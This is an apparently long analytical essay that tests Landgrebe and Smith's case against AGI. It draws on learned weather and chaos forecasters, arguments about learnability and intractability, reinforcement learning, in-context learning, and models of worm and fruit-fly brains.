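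Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained Panda, a forecasting network, only on chaotic systems. They started with 129 known systems, altered their parameters, coupled them in pairs and kept the chaotic results, until they had about 20,000. They kept 20 of the original systems, and every system derived from them, out of training and tested Panda on about 9,300 systems from that group. It made smaller errors than the general forecasters they compared it with. It also did better than a version of Chronos retrained on the same chaotic data when they tested both on recordings of a real double pendulum, crawling worms and electronic circuits.

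Lai and colleagues found that training on more systems reduced the error on new ones, even when the total amount of training data stayed the same. They varied the training data from about 156 systems with 128 starting points each to 20,000 systems with one each. This suggests that a learner can prepare for novelty by practising on many different things, although the new systems here were generated in the same way as the old ones. A new joke or a new kind of contract may not be a variation on the old ones in that sense.

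Panda's long forecasts flatten out towards the average. DynaMix, a much smaller network with about 10,000 weights, does better over the long run. Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, trained it on simulations of just 34 systems and tested it on 54 others. DynaMix's forecast of the Lorenz system had a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.96, compared with an estimated 0.87 for the true series. The Chronos forecast had an exponent of 0.02, so it was almost periodic and no longer chaotic.

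### Weather and hurricanes

A learned weather model is a neural network that takes the present state of the atmosphere and predicts its state 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast ten days ahead, it takes each output as its next input. The model learns from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) say that such models outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing, and that leading forecasting centres are bringing them into regular use.

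Lorenz and others had long doubted that anyone could forecast the weather skilfully from past data alone. In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find two closely matching states of the atmosphere over a whole hemisphere. The calculation may well be right, but the networks don't need such a match. They learn how parts of the pattern develop, and those parts recur far more often than the whole. The same reply applies to Landgrebe and Smith's point that situations in human life never repeat exactly, provided that their parts recur.

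These forecasts still rely partly on explicit physical equations written by people. The training data come from the reanalysis, which a physics-based weather model produces by combining scattered observations.

Tropical cyclones are a demanding test because they are rare and violent. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, about 50 here, that together show the range of likely outcomes. GenCast and FGN come from Google DeepMind, and FourCastNet 3 comes from Nvidia. The researchers, from French research institutes and the insurer AXA, turned each ensemble's predicted storm positions into a map of probability density and checked the density at the storm's true position.

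| Learned model | Seasons | Storms compared | Storms on which its track forecast beat the physics ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast | 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| GenCast, version adjusted to operational data | 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN | 2025 | 41 | about 90% |

In a typical case, FGN gave the storm's true position about 2.5 times as much probability density as the physics ensemble did, a ratio converted from the logarithmic scores that Chalumeau and colleagues report. FGN was also better at placing the strongest winds and lowest pressures. The scores leave out ensemble members in which the tracking program could not find the storm, but this hardly favours FGN, since the program found the storm in 79 per cent of FGN's forecasts and 66 per cent of the physics-based ones.

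The physics ensemble predicted peak winds better. Its average error stayed below 10 per cent, while both DeepMind models tended to underestimate them. Learned models can also be weak on rare tracks. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), an earlier learned model, Pangu-Weather, predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on storms that suddenly turned, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

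### Good forecasts from the wrong error growth

The horizon formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In the real atmosphere, errors in the smallest features grow fastest. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an error in features 1,000 kilometres wide takes five days to spoil the forecast of the largest weather patterns. An error in features half as wide takes two and a half days to spread up to 1,000 kilometres, and the time halves again with each halving of the width. Even perfect measurements down to the tiniest eddy would then give a horizon of only 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect in the strict sense. It is a harsher limit than the one in the Lorenz system, where more accurate measurements can extend the horizon without limit.

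In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig reported that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the butterfly effect. When they made the initial errors very small, the errors still grew slowly. A learned model can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how far ahead the weather is predictable in principle, even if its daily forecasts are excellent.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirmed the finding and looked for its cause. They also trained networks to work out past weather from present weather. One network was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Working backwards should be practically impossible, because friction and heat loss erase information, and a physics-based calculation becomes unstable in reverse.

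Their explanation is that the training data leave out the small, fast motions. They tested it on a simple system, also due to Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that learned from everything reproduced the explosive error growth, and forecast the slow variables badly. Networks that learned from only the slow variables, at longer time steps, missed the explosive growth, and their forecasts were about seven times as accurate. Pangu-Weather gave a similar result. Its 24-hour network was skilful for 9.3 days, while its one-hour network, run continuously, was skilful for only 2.0 days and came closer to the physical pattern of error growth. (The one-hour network also has to run 24 times as often, which gives its own mistakes more chances to accumulate.)

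Landgrebe and Smith treat the many interacting scales of a complex system as an obstacle to modelling it, but here the networks forecast the large scales better when the engineers left out the small ones. The networks apparently learned the usual effect of the small motions on the large ones, which is enough for a ten-day forecast. But the same experiments also suggest that a network can forecast well without having captured how the atmosphere works.

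### Outside the range of the training data

Many systems have several stable regimes. A neuron, for example, may rest or fire repeatedly, depending on its starting state. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) proved in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that a general-purpose learner without suitable built-in assumptions will usually fail to learn a regime that its data don't cover.

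For example, suppose the true rule is dx/dt = x − x³, so that positive x moves towards 1 and negative x towards −1. An engineer has data only for positive x. The rule dx/dt = x − |x|³ fits those data equally well, because the two formulas are identical when x is positive. From x = −0.5, however, the true rule takes the system towards −1, while the other takes it towards minus infinity. The engineer cannot tell which rule is right by collecting more data for positive x. An engineer who assumes that the rule is a polynomial will find x − x³ and get the negative side right too, but that assumption has to come from outside the data.

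Göring and colleagues also show that the error from missing a regime is proportional to the size of the region of starting points that lead to it. Their result allows that such systems can have a model, but implies that fitting alone won't find one. Well-chosen assumptions therefore give scientific theories an advantage, which can be easy to miss when a fitted model scores well on forecasts.

Weather models can fail in a similar way on "gray swans", events that are physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. In a 2025 study, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and others retrained an earlier version of FourCastNet without any category 3 to 5 cyclones in its data and tested it on category 5 storms. It forecast ordinary weather as well as before, but couldn't forecast the category 5 storms accurately. It had not learned from weaker storms how strong a storm can become. When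 the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network retained some skill at forecasting them in that basin, apparently because it had learned about strong storms elsewhere.

That study supports Landgrebe and Smith's warning about distribution shift better than anything in their own essay. It also shows the warning's limits, because how well a model handles new data depends on how those data differ from its training data. A shift from one ocean to another hurt performance much less than a shift from weak storms to strong ones.

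### Partial models and changing rules

None of this refutes B2, because Landgrebe and Smith already accept partial models of the weather. They wrote in 2021 that weather forecasts are never accurate over longer periods. A learned model that forecasts ten days ahead more accurately than a physics-based model does not show that longer forecasts can be accurate.

The forecasts do refute the idea that someone must write down the equations of a chaotic or complex system to predict it usefully. Landgrebe and Smith don't state the idea in that form, but it makes their argument look stronger than it is. A reader who learns that nobody can write the equations for a conversation may conclude that nobody can predict anything worthwhile about one, but the forecasts of flame fronts show that this doesn't follow.

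Simon extends this to the argument from coping, noting that the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If these models are good enough, an AGI needs nothing better to cope as well as people do. If they aren't, people don't cope with hurricanes, and an AGI wouldn't have to either.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger for systems whose rules change, such as markets. Traders may change their behaviour because of a forecast. If enough of them believe that a price will rise next week, they buy today, which raises the price early and makes the forecast wrong. Air obeys the same physical laws in a record-breaking storm as in a light breeze, so a network that fails on the storm has failed to learn something that was also true in calmer weather.

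Even in simulations, learned models have trouble when a system passes a tipping point into a new regime. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda on a simulated food chain that can collapse. Panda predicted several cycles accurately but could not reliably detect the collapse. Hemmer and Durstewitz likewise report that DynaMix has severe difficulty with tipping points and changing statistics.

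Durstewitz and colleagues describe one success, a network that learned from a simulated neuron while one of the neuron's parameters slowly drifted. The network correctly predicted that the neuron would switch from firing in bursts to firing steadily, although its training data ended before the switch. They say that predicting unseen regimes is intractable in general, but becomes easier with training on related systems or with the right built-in assumptions. The neuron followed the same equations throughout, and only a parameter changed. Nobody knows whether equally stable rules underlie the changes in a market or a playground.

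## Deciding whether a learning system needs a model of what it imitates

The main objection to the argument concerns B1, the premise that engineers can emulate a system only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Training seems to avoid this requirement, because an engineer can fit a network to examples of how people respond to situations without a theory of the brain. Rapaport quotes a remark the computer scientist Edward Fredkin made in the 1970s, that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers.

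### Models of the brain, models of behaviour and policies

Suppose a hospital wants software to do the work of a triage nurse, who decides how urgently each new patient needs a doctor. A model of the generator would represent what produces her decisions, which is her brain and whatever affects it. A model of her outputs would represent only the relation between what she sees and what she decides, and an engineer could fit one to 100,000 of her past decisions. A policy, or rule for acting, would also assign each patient a level of urgency, but the engineer would judge it by what happens to the patients rather than by whether the nurse would have agreed.

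If the nurse puts 5 patients in 100 in the wrong category, a perfect model of her outputs makes the same 5 mistakes. A policy that gets those 5 right but makes 3 mistakes on other patients differs from her on 8 patients in 100. It predicts her outputs less accurately, but the hospital would prefer it because it makes fewer mistakes.

A chatbot usually starts as a model of outputs, because it first learns to continue samples of text. Later training that rewards useful answers can turn it into a policy.

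B1 is plausible if the model must describe the inner process that produces the behaviour and emulation means copying that process, but then it doesn't apply to a machine that behaves well by some other process. If a model of the outputs is enough, B1 is almost trivially true, because any program that reproduces a person's behaviour also predicts it. A trained network could then be the model that B1 requires, and B2 would have to rule out good enough networks as well as good enough equations.

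Prediction is also a strange requirement for someone who only has to respond well. When a colleague asks "How was your weekend?", thousands of answers would be fine. Nobody can predict which one a given person will choose, yet almost anyone can give one. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines fail at conversation partly because nobody can build models that predict what will happen in one. Rapaport asks why an AI would need such predictions, and whether a partial model would let it converse imperfectly, as people do.

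### Implicit models as an answer to the objection

Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network, though an implicit model, is still one very long equation. If mathematics cannot capture a complex system, it makes no difference whether a person or an optimisation procedure wrote the equation.

Landgrebe and Smith allowed in 2021 that engineers may build some devices by trial and error, but said that if such a device does its job, someone has a mathematical model of how it works or can build one. A neural network is an especially clear case because it runs on a computer and is therefore an algorithm.

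They are right about this, but the point doesn't help B1. A model of how the device works is different from a model of the thing it replaces. The triage software is a complete mathematical description of itself, so anyone with the weights can calculate what it will do with any patient, yet nobody modelled the nurse's brain to build it. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith justified B1 by saying that engineers need a model that predicts "the behaviour of the artifact", and a trained network meets that condition automatically.

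The condition becomes harder to meet if engineers must also know beforehand that the behaviour will be adequate. They may be able to calculate the output for any one patient without knowing whether the outputs for all possible patients are safe. Landgrebe and Smith make this demand of self-driving cars, which they say need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't have it either, and that the relevant question is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents. A lack of proof may be a good reason to keep a machine off the road, but it doesn't show that the machine can't drive.

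With this reply, the argument therefore depends entirely on B2. Landgrebe and Smith support B2 for implicit models with three claims about data: human behaviour offers no distribution to sample from, networks capture only the regular patterns in their samples, and there are far too many possible conversations to learn from. The bent-coin example has already shown that non-ergodicity doesn't establish the first claim, so the other two remain to be examined.

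### Counting conversations and counting sums

Landgrebe and Smith describe a conversation as a sequence of utterances and responses in which each depends on the others. After a few exchanges, they say, the possible sequences outnumber the stars in our galaxy, and after a few more, they outnumber the stars in the universe. They conclude that nobody can obtain the material to train a model for real conversation.

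The numbers are right. If a speaker could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, four turns would allow 10¹² conversations, more than the few hundred billion stars in the galaxy. Nine turns would allow 10²⁷, more than the usual estimates of the number of stars in the observable universe.

There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits, so a trillion worked examples of addition would cover only one pair in 10²⁸. Children still learn to add such numbers from a few hundred examples, because they learn a rule. They add the digits in each column, starting from the right, and carry a 1 when the total is 10 or more. Each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so the procedure requires only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 facts. The number of possible cases indicates how much data a learner needs only if the cases have nothing in common.

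Whether a network finds such a rule depends on its design. An n-gram model, an early kind of language model, predicts each symbol from a fixed number of preceding ones. It cannot add arbitrary integers, as the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). If the numbers are long enough, the digits it needs lie too far back. Transformers can look further back, but in 2023 Nayoung Lee and colleagues found that small transformers trained on sums failed on numbers longer than those in training. In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues labelled each digit with its position in the number, so that a network could easily tell which digits belonged in the same column. After training on sums of up to 20 digits, their network added 100-digit numbers with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

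These experiments partly support both sides. The networks that failed had apparently learned something that worked only for familiar lengths, which is what Landgrebe and Smith would expect. The network with position labels handled about 10²⁰⁰ possible sums after training on a negligible share of them. It succeeded because its designers built in something they knew about addition.

Nobody knows a rule for conversation as short as the one for addition. Landgrebe and Smith could say that this is the difference between the two. But their argument would then depend on conversations lacking shared structure, and the star-counting would add nothing to it. Their own account of how people manage conversation also suggests a good deal of structure. In a passage Rapaport quotes, they say that language itself narrows the range of meanings a listener has to search, with help from shared knowledge and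 the speaker's intentions.

A learner can also do more with regular patterns than the phrase suggests. The rule for carrying digits is a regular pattern in worked sums, and it determines the answers to sums that nobody has written down. Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they say that performance declines on inputs poorly represented in the training data, and that language models then invent journal articles or valleys in Switzerland. A network may have learned a good rule for one kind of question but only how to produce plausible-sounding answers to another.

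### What the universal approximation theorem proves

Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to a theorem according to which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. In its simplest form it concerns networks with one hidden layer, which compute

g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

Here x is a list of input numbers, A, b and C contain the weights, and σ is the nonlinear function that each unit applies. If σ is not a polynomial, then for any continuous function f, any compact set K of inputs and any margin ε > 0, some network of this form stays within ε of f everywhere on K. A compact set here is a bounded set that includes its own edges. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved early versions of this result in 1989.

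For example, let f be x² for x between 0 and 1, and let σ(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Two units are enough for

g(x) = 0.5 σ(x) + σ(x − 0.5)

which joins three points on the curve with straight lines and is never wrong by more than 0.0625. Ten units, joining eleven points, reduce the largest error to 0.0025. At x = 3, however, the ten-unit network gives 4.8 when the true value is 9, because the theorem promises nothing outside K.

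Landgrebe and Smith put three limits on the theorem. One is that it proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training on finite data will find them. This is correct, and it is their most important point. A list pairing every possible input with a good response would also represent the function, but that doesn't mean engineers could write the list.

The theorem is also limited to fixed functions on compact domains, while complex systems have open and shifting ones. Any real machine meets the literal requirement of a compact domain. There is a longest text it can read and a brightest pixel its camera can record, so a single bounded set contains every input it could receive. A new joke is an unfamiliar point inside that set. The training data may contain nothing close to the joke, which is again a problem about learning.

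The theorem's remaining limit is that it presupposes a stable mapping from inputs to outputs, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that one exists for human behaviour. They are partly right, since the same person may answer the same question differently on different days. Adding context to the input won't help if the right answer changes for reasons that the context doesn't include. But a person given the same input couldn't answer well either. And a policy needs only one adequate way of responding, of which there may be many, so it doesn't have to reproduce any particular person's mapping.

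Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the theorem shows that representational capacity "is not the bottleneck". This is a substantial concession, because it means that they don't object to networks as such. Guerzhoy sorts arguments against language models by whether they are meant to show that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable, unlearnable from feasible amounts of data, beyond what the networks can represent, or not a computational process at all. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many are only arguments about learning, even when they appear stronger. Landgrebe and Smith's case against trained networks belongs with these. The theorem doesn't cover learning, so it can't settle such an argument for either side.

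### Learning by reward

Landgrebe and Smith's sampling argument fits imitation best, because imitation starts from a fixed collection of human behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a system produces its own data by acting. It receives a number called a reward and changes its weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.

Suppose a clinic's program has two ways to word an appointment reminder, A and B. It sends B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h is an adjustable number that starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. The reward r is 1 if the patient turns up and 0 if not, and the average reward so far, b, is 0.5. After sending B, a standard method changes h to

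h + (r − b)(1 − p)

If the patient turns up, h becomes 0.25 and p rises to about 0.56. If not, h becomes −0.25 and p falls to about 0.44. The program has no model of patients, and nobody has shown it the correct choice. If patients later begin to ignore B, the rewards change and p falls again, as long as the program still sends B sometimes.

In 2017 Google DeepMind showed that a program could master the closed world of the board game Go without copying people. The program, AlphaGo Zero, received the rules but no human games and had no model of a Go player's brain. It played itself 4.9 million times over three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

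Landgrebe and Smith deny that the method extends to open environments. Writing about a standard definition in which an agent's success is the expected sum of its rewards,

V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

they object that the definition treats the environment as static, so it cannot describe a predator following its prey, and that adding up rewards step by step misses the patterns that real animals meet. They also say that nobody can supply suitable reward sequences for training, because no stochastic process exists to generate them.

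The objection about static environments rests on a misreading. In that definition, the environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions, so it can include prey that flees when approached. Adding rewards is not very restrictive either, since every reward can be zero until the end, as in Go. The clinic's program needs no one to generate its rewards in advance, because the patients supply them. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose definition of intelligence Landgrebe and Smith adopted in the same paper, made a similar point when he said that the world is its own best model.

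Landgrebe and Smith could make a better objection, which is that learning by reward may replace the need to model the brain with a need to model the environment. AlphaGo Zero could practise millions of times because a computer can simulate Go exactly. A system learning to run a hospital could not practise millions of times on a real one, and simulating one would require modelling a complex system.

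How good the simulation must be is an empirical question, and experiments with robots give some evidence. In 2020 Joonho Lee and colleagues used rewards to train a controller for a four-legged robot in simulation, on rigid ground of many shapes. The real robot then walked through mud, snow, loose rubble and running water, none of which the simulation had contained. The result also bears on practical intelligence, for which Landgrebe and Smith say no relevant training data could ever be available. The robot learned its skill through practice, without anyone writing down how to balance in mud. But walking is only a small part of what Landgrebe and Smith mean by practical intelligence.

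Systems trained by reward can still fail badly when something unusual happens. KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person, also learned by playing itself. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that an opponent they had trained to exploit KataGo won more than 97 per cent of games against it when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength. The opponent won by luring KataGo into blunders that a decent human player would avoid, and human experts learned to do the same. KataGo had this weakness after millions of games, even though the rules of Go never changed.

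Engineers often train language models with both imitation and reward. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had rewarded a model already trained on text, mainly for correct final answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The model had no human solutions to copy at that stage, and its success rate on a mathematics competition rose from about 16 to more than 70 per cent. Yang Yue and colleagues then found that models could often solve the same problems before such training if they had enough attempts, so reward had mainly made existing abilities more reliable. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer on a wider mix of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model never solved in any number of attempts.

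### Learning within a prompt

A trained network can also learn from its prompt, the text a user gives it, much as networks trained on coin flips adapted to the coin being flipped. In that case, training has produced something closer to a method of learning than to a store of responses.

Shivam Garg and colleagues studied this ability with linear functions in 2022. Each of their prompts used a different rule with 20 random numbers, w₁ to w₂₀, and gave examples of inputs together with the output

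y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Solving for the 20 unknowns by algebra takes 20 examples. The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained needed about as many to make nearly exact predictions for rules that were not in its training data. It did this without a fixed sample of human behaviour that contained those rules.

Allan Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that a network's ability to learn a new rule from a prompt depends on the variety in its training data. A network trained on only a limited set of rules treated every new prompt as if its rule came from that set. Beyond a certain number of different training rules, it could learn new ones. In the same year, Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their transformers learned functions from each of several families but did poorly on mixtures of functions from two families. A person who understood both families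 might have tried the mixture, which these small networks apparently could not do.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will be unable to handle sequences of symbols absent from their training material. They cite experiments, published in 2025 by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, that tested models on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With enough discs, the models' accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt explained the procedure.

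Those experiments tested whether models could carry out a very long procedure without error, as well as whether they could handle something new. Fifteen discs require 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves. Alex Lawsen replied that the models had reached limits on answer length, and that they did well when asked for a program that prints the moves. The general prediction is already false, since the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 was certainly not in anyone's training material. Landgrebe and Smith could make the weaker claim that machines will always fail on some new sequences, which is probably true, but this is also true of people.

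### The attempt to prove that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that no feasible amount of learning could produce human-like behaviour. If the proof holds, these experiments are irrelevant. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is computation, which implies that a suitable program exists. They claim that nobody can find it by learning from data in any realistic time.

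They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many perfect examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations and human behaviours. Each situation s is a string of up to n binary digits, and B_s is the set of behaviours that would be appropriate in it, out of a larger set B of possible behaviours. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

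The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking an appropriate behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her probability of success also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

This is a very low standard. If 8 of 1,024 behaviours are appropriate, random choice succeeds 0.78 per cent of the time. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n, a program that succeeded 0.88 per cent of the time would pass. Van Rooij and colleagues nonetheless state, in what they call the Ingenia theorem, that the task is intractable. Roughly, this means that the time needed grows so fast with n that the task would take impractically long even for modest situations.

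The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. Given examples of binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether some efficient program below a certain size predicts every label, or no program below that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, M, for her task. Someone could give M the labelled strings in place of human behaviour, run it many times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly produce one that beats chance. If none exists, no program M produces can beat chance by a noticeable margin. The best test score would therefore show whether a perfect program exists, and M would have solved an intractable problem. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M cannot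 exist, that AI systems built in the near future will be at best "decoys", and that rigorous testing will show that systems that seem human-like are not.

The difficulty is in replacing human behaviour with the labelled strings. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues use D for the distribution of human behaviour when they describe the task, but for any distribution that a fast program can sample from when they prove the theorem. A method might work on human behaviour but not on the strings in Hirahara's problem, in which case the proof fails. If Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on every such distribution, the theorem is correct, but it shows only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

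Guerzhoy shows the mistake by applying the same proof to other tasks. The proof works equally well if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels of the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of pictures, so it would show that no one can train a network to classify them, yet researchers did so in 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial to learn. Similarly, drawing up a timetable is intractable in general, yet schools produce one every year.

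Van Rooij and colleagues might defend the replacement by appealing to the generality of human thought, which they emphasise. People can follow any procedure with pen and paper, so human behaviour might contain every computable pattern, including the unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy doubts this defence. People who follow a long procedure write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has an easier task. If someone enciphers messages with a secret list of random numbers, no learner can predict the result from the messages alone, but neither can a human observer, so a machine doesn't have to solve such problems to match people.

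Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that AGI by learning is possible. An adequate proof of intractability would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to consider the assumptions built into particular learners. In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. The usual proofs of intractability assume that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. If producing human-level language were intractable for every physical process, either this assumption would be wrong or the appearance of people on Earth would have been an exponentially unlikely accident.

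That argument works against the broad statement by van Rooij and colleagues that their result covers any means of producing the AI. It works less well against their narrower claim, since evolution did not learn from a sample of human conversations and had a few billion years. Landgrebe and Smith reply to arguments from evolution that nobody knows how to reproduce the pressures that led to intelligence. They may be right, but evolution produced brains without a model of them, which counts against any general principle that intelligence can come only from a process guided by such a model.

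### The assumption about the data

Each of these arguments depends on an assumption about the situations a machine will face. Landgrebe and Smith assume that the situations come from no stable distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that there is a distribution but allow it to be almost anything. If it could be anything at all, no learner would have an advantage over any other, and past experience would not help it handle new situations.

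*The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026) proves a simple theorem about the opposite claim, that a machine has general intelligence. If a machine is scored from 0 to 1 on each task in a finite list, its lowest expected score over all possible weightings of the tasks equals its score on its worst task. A machine that scores 0.95 at budgeting, 0.9 at triage and 0.1 at explaining puns is therefore guaranteed only 0.1, because someone could give all the weight to puns. Anyone who claims that a machine has general intelligence must specify which tasks count and how much. The theorem also applies to a human administrator who is very bad at explaining puns, so a fair test of AGI can't require good performance under every weighting.

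The decisive question is whether the situations in human life share enough structure with a feasible amount of earlier experience, and whether the learner's built-in assumptions suit that structure. If so, a network can respond well to new conversations, just as a network with position labels can add numbers it wasn't trained on. If not, more data of the same kind will leave it with gaps like KataGo's.

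People show that the assumption holds for at least one kind of learner. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day will have met about 220 million by the age of 20. That is a tiny sample of what people could say, yet by then they can converse with strangers about almost anything. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that such a person starts with an evolved brain, a body and intentions of their own, which no training set supplies. Engineers would have to provide substitutes for whichever of these matter, either through the learner's design or through much more data and practice. None of the arguments about counting, approximation or intractability shows that engineers can't do this.

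## Checking the claim against predictive models of brains and behaviour

Landgrebe and Smith also say that nobody knows exactly how the mind works, but that neuroscience has shown its workings "resist mathematical modelling". They cite as evidence a standard textbook, *Principles of Neural Science*, whose 1,696 pages contain almost no mathematics, and say this is not about to change.

Research papers are better evidence here than a textbook, and several now report models that predict what neurons or people will do. Landgrebe and Smith can reply, as they can about the weather, that they never denied that partial models are possible, so even an accurate model of a few behaviours cannot refute B2. Such a model can still show whether novelty and changing context make models fail as regularly as their argument suggests.

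### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of its wiring, with about 5,000 chemical synapses (junctions where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next). *Your Book Review* counts the worm as evidence for the book's argument, because researchers have the whole map and still can't model the animal's behaviour.

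That remains true of its behaviour as a whole. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the attempts so far. One of the most advanced, BAAIWorm, represents 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles, whose movements change what the neurons sense. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. It does nothing else, whereas real worms also learn, sleep and search for food. The model's data come from many animals, so it represents a typical worm rather than a particular one.

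In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues instead fitted neural networks to recordings of neural activity from 284 worms. They trained the networks on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second half, so the networks were predicting the activity of particular worms. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. The error fell steadily as the researchers added data, and if that trend continued, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The trend may not continue, because noise or chaos could limit how far ahead the activity can be predicted, as chaos does in the Lorenz system.

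A wiring map leaves out much of what determines a worm's behaviour. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to stimulate neurons one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not travel as the map suggested, because neurons also release substances that act on other neurons away from the synapses. No simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides, a large family of such substances. Even two worms of the same age can differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections.

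These findings fit Landgrebe and Smith's description of nervous systems as complex, so they give B3 some indirect support. They give B2 little support, because researchers have not yet made the measurements that a good model would need. No large collection of recordings covers even 90 per cent of the worm's neurons at once.

### The fruit fly

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain into a working model with about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting level. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. A neuron whose voltage reaches a threshold fires and resets. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each synapse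 adds 0.3 millivolts and the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest. A neuron with ten synapses onto another must then fire three times in quick succession to make it fire. The strength of a single synapse is the model's only free parameter.

The researchers tested the model by using light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watching whether the flies extended their feeding tube. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and 4 of those did. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, but always predicting "no" would have scored 87 per cent, since only 14 types had the effect. Identifying 10 of those 14 while wrongly including only one other type is more impressive. The result also depended on the real wiring. When the researchers shuffled the model's connection strengths, activating the sugar-sensing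 neurons triggered the feeding response in 1 simulation out of 100, compared with every simulation before the shuffling.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They knew how 64 types of neuron connect but not the neurons' electrical properties, which left 734 unknown numbers in a network of 45,669 neurons. They set these by training the network to estimate motion in videos, without using any recordings from flies. Experiments had already established whether 32 of the types respond more strongly to brightening or to dimming, and the median prediction of the trained networks was right for all 32. Networks with the same wiring but random values for the unknown numbers poorly predicted which direction of motion a neuron prefers. The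 researchers therefore needed training as well as an explicit wiring diagram, without which they would have had to find more than a million numbers.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems combined these two models with a simulated fly body that has 87 joints. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the announcement. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and then eats.

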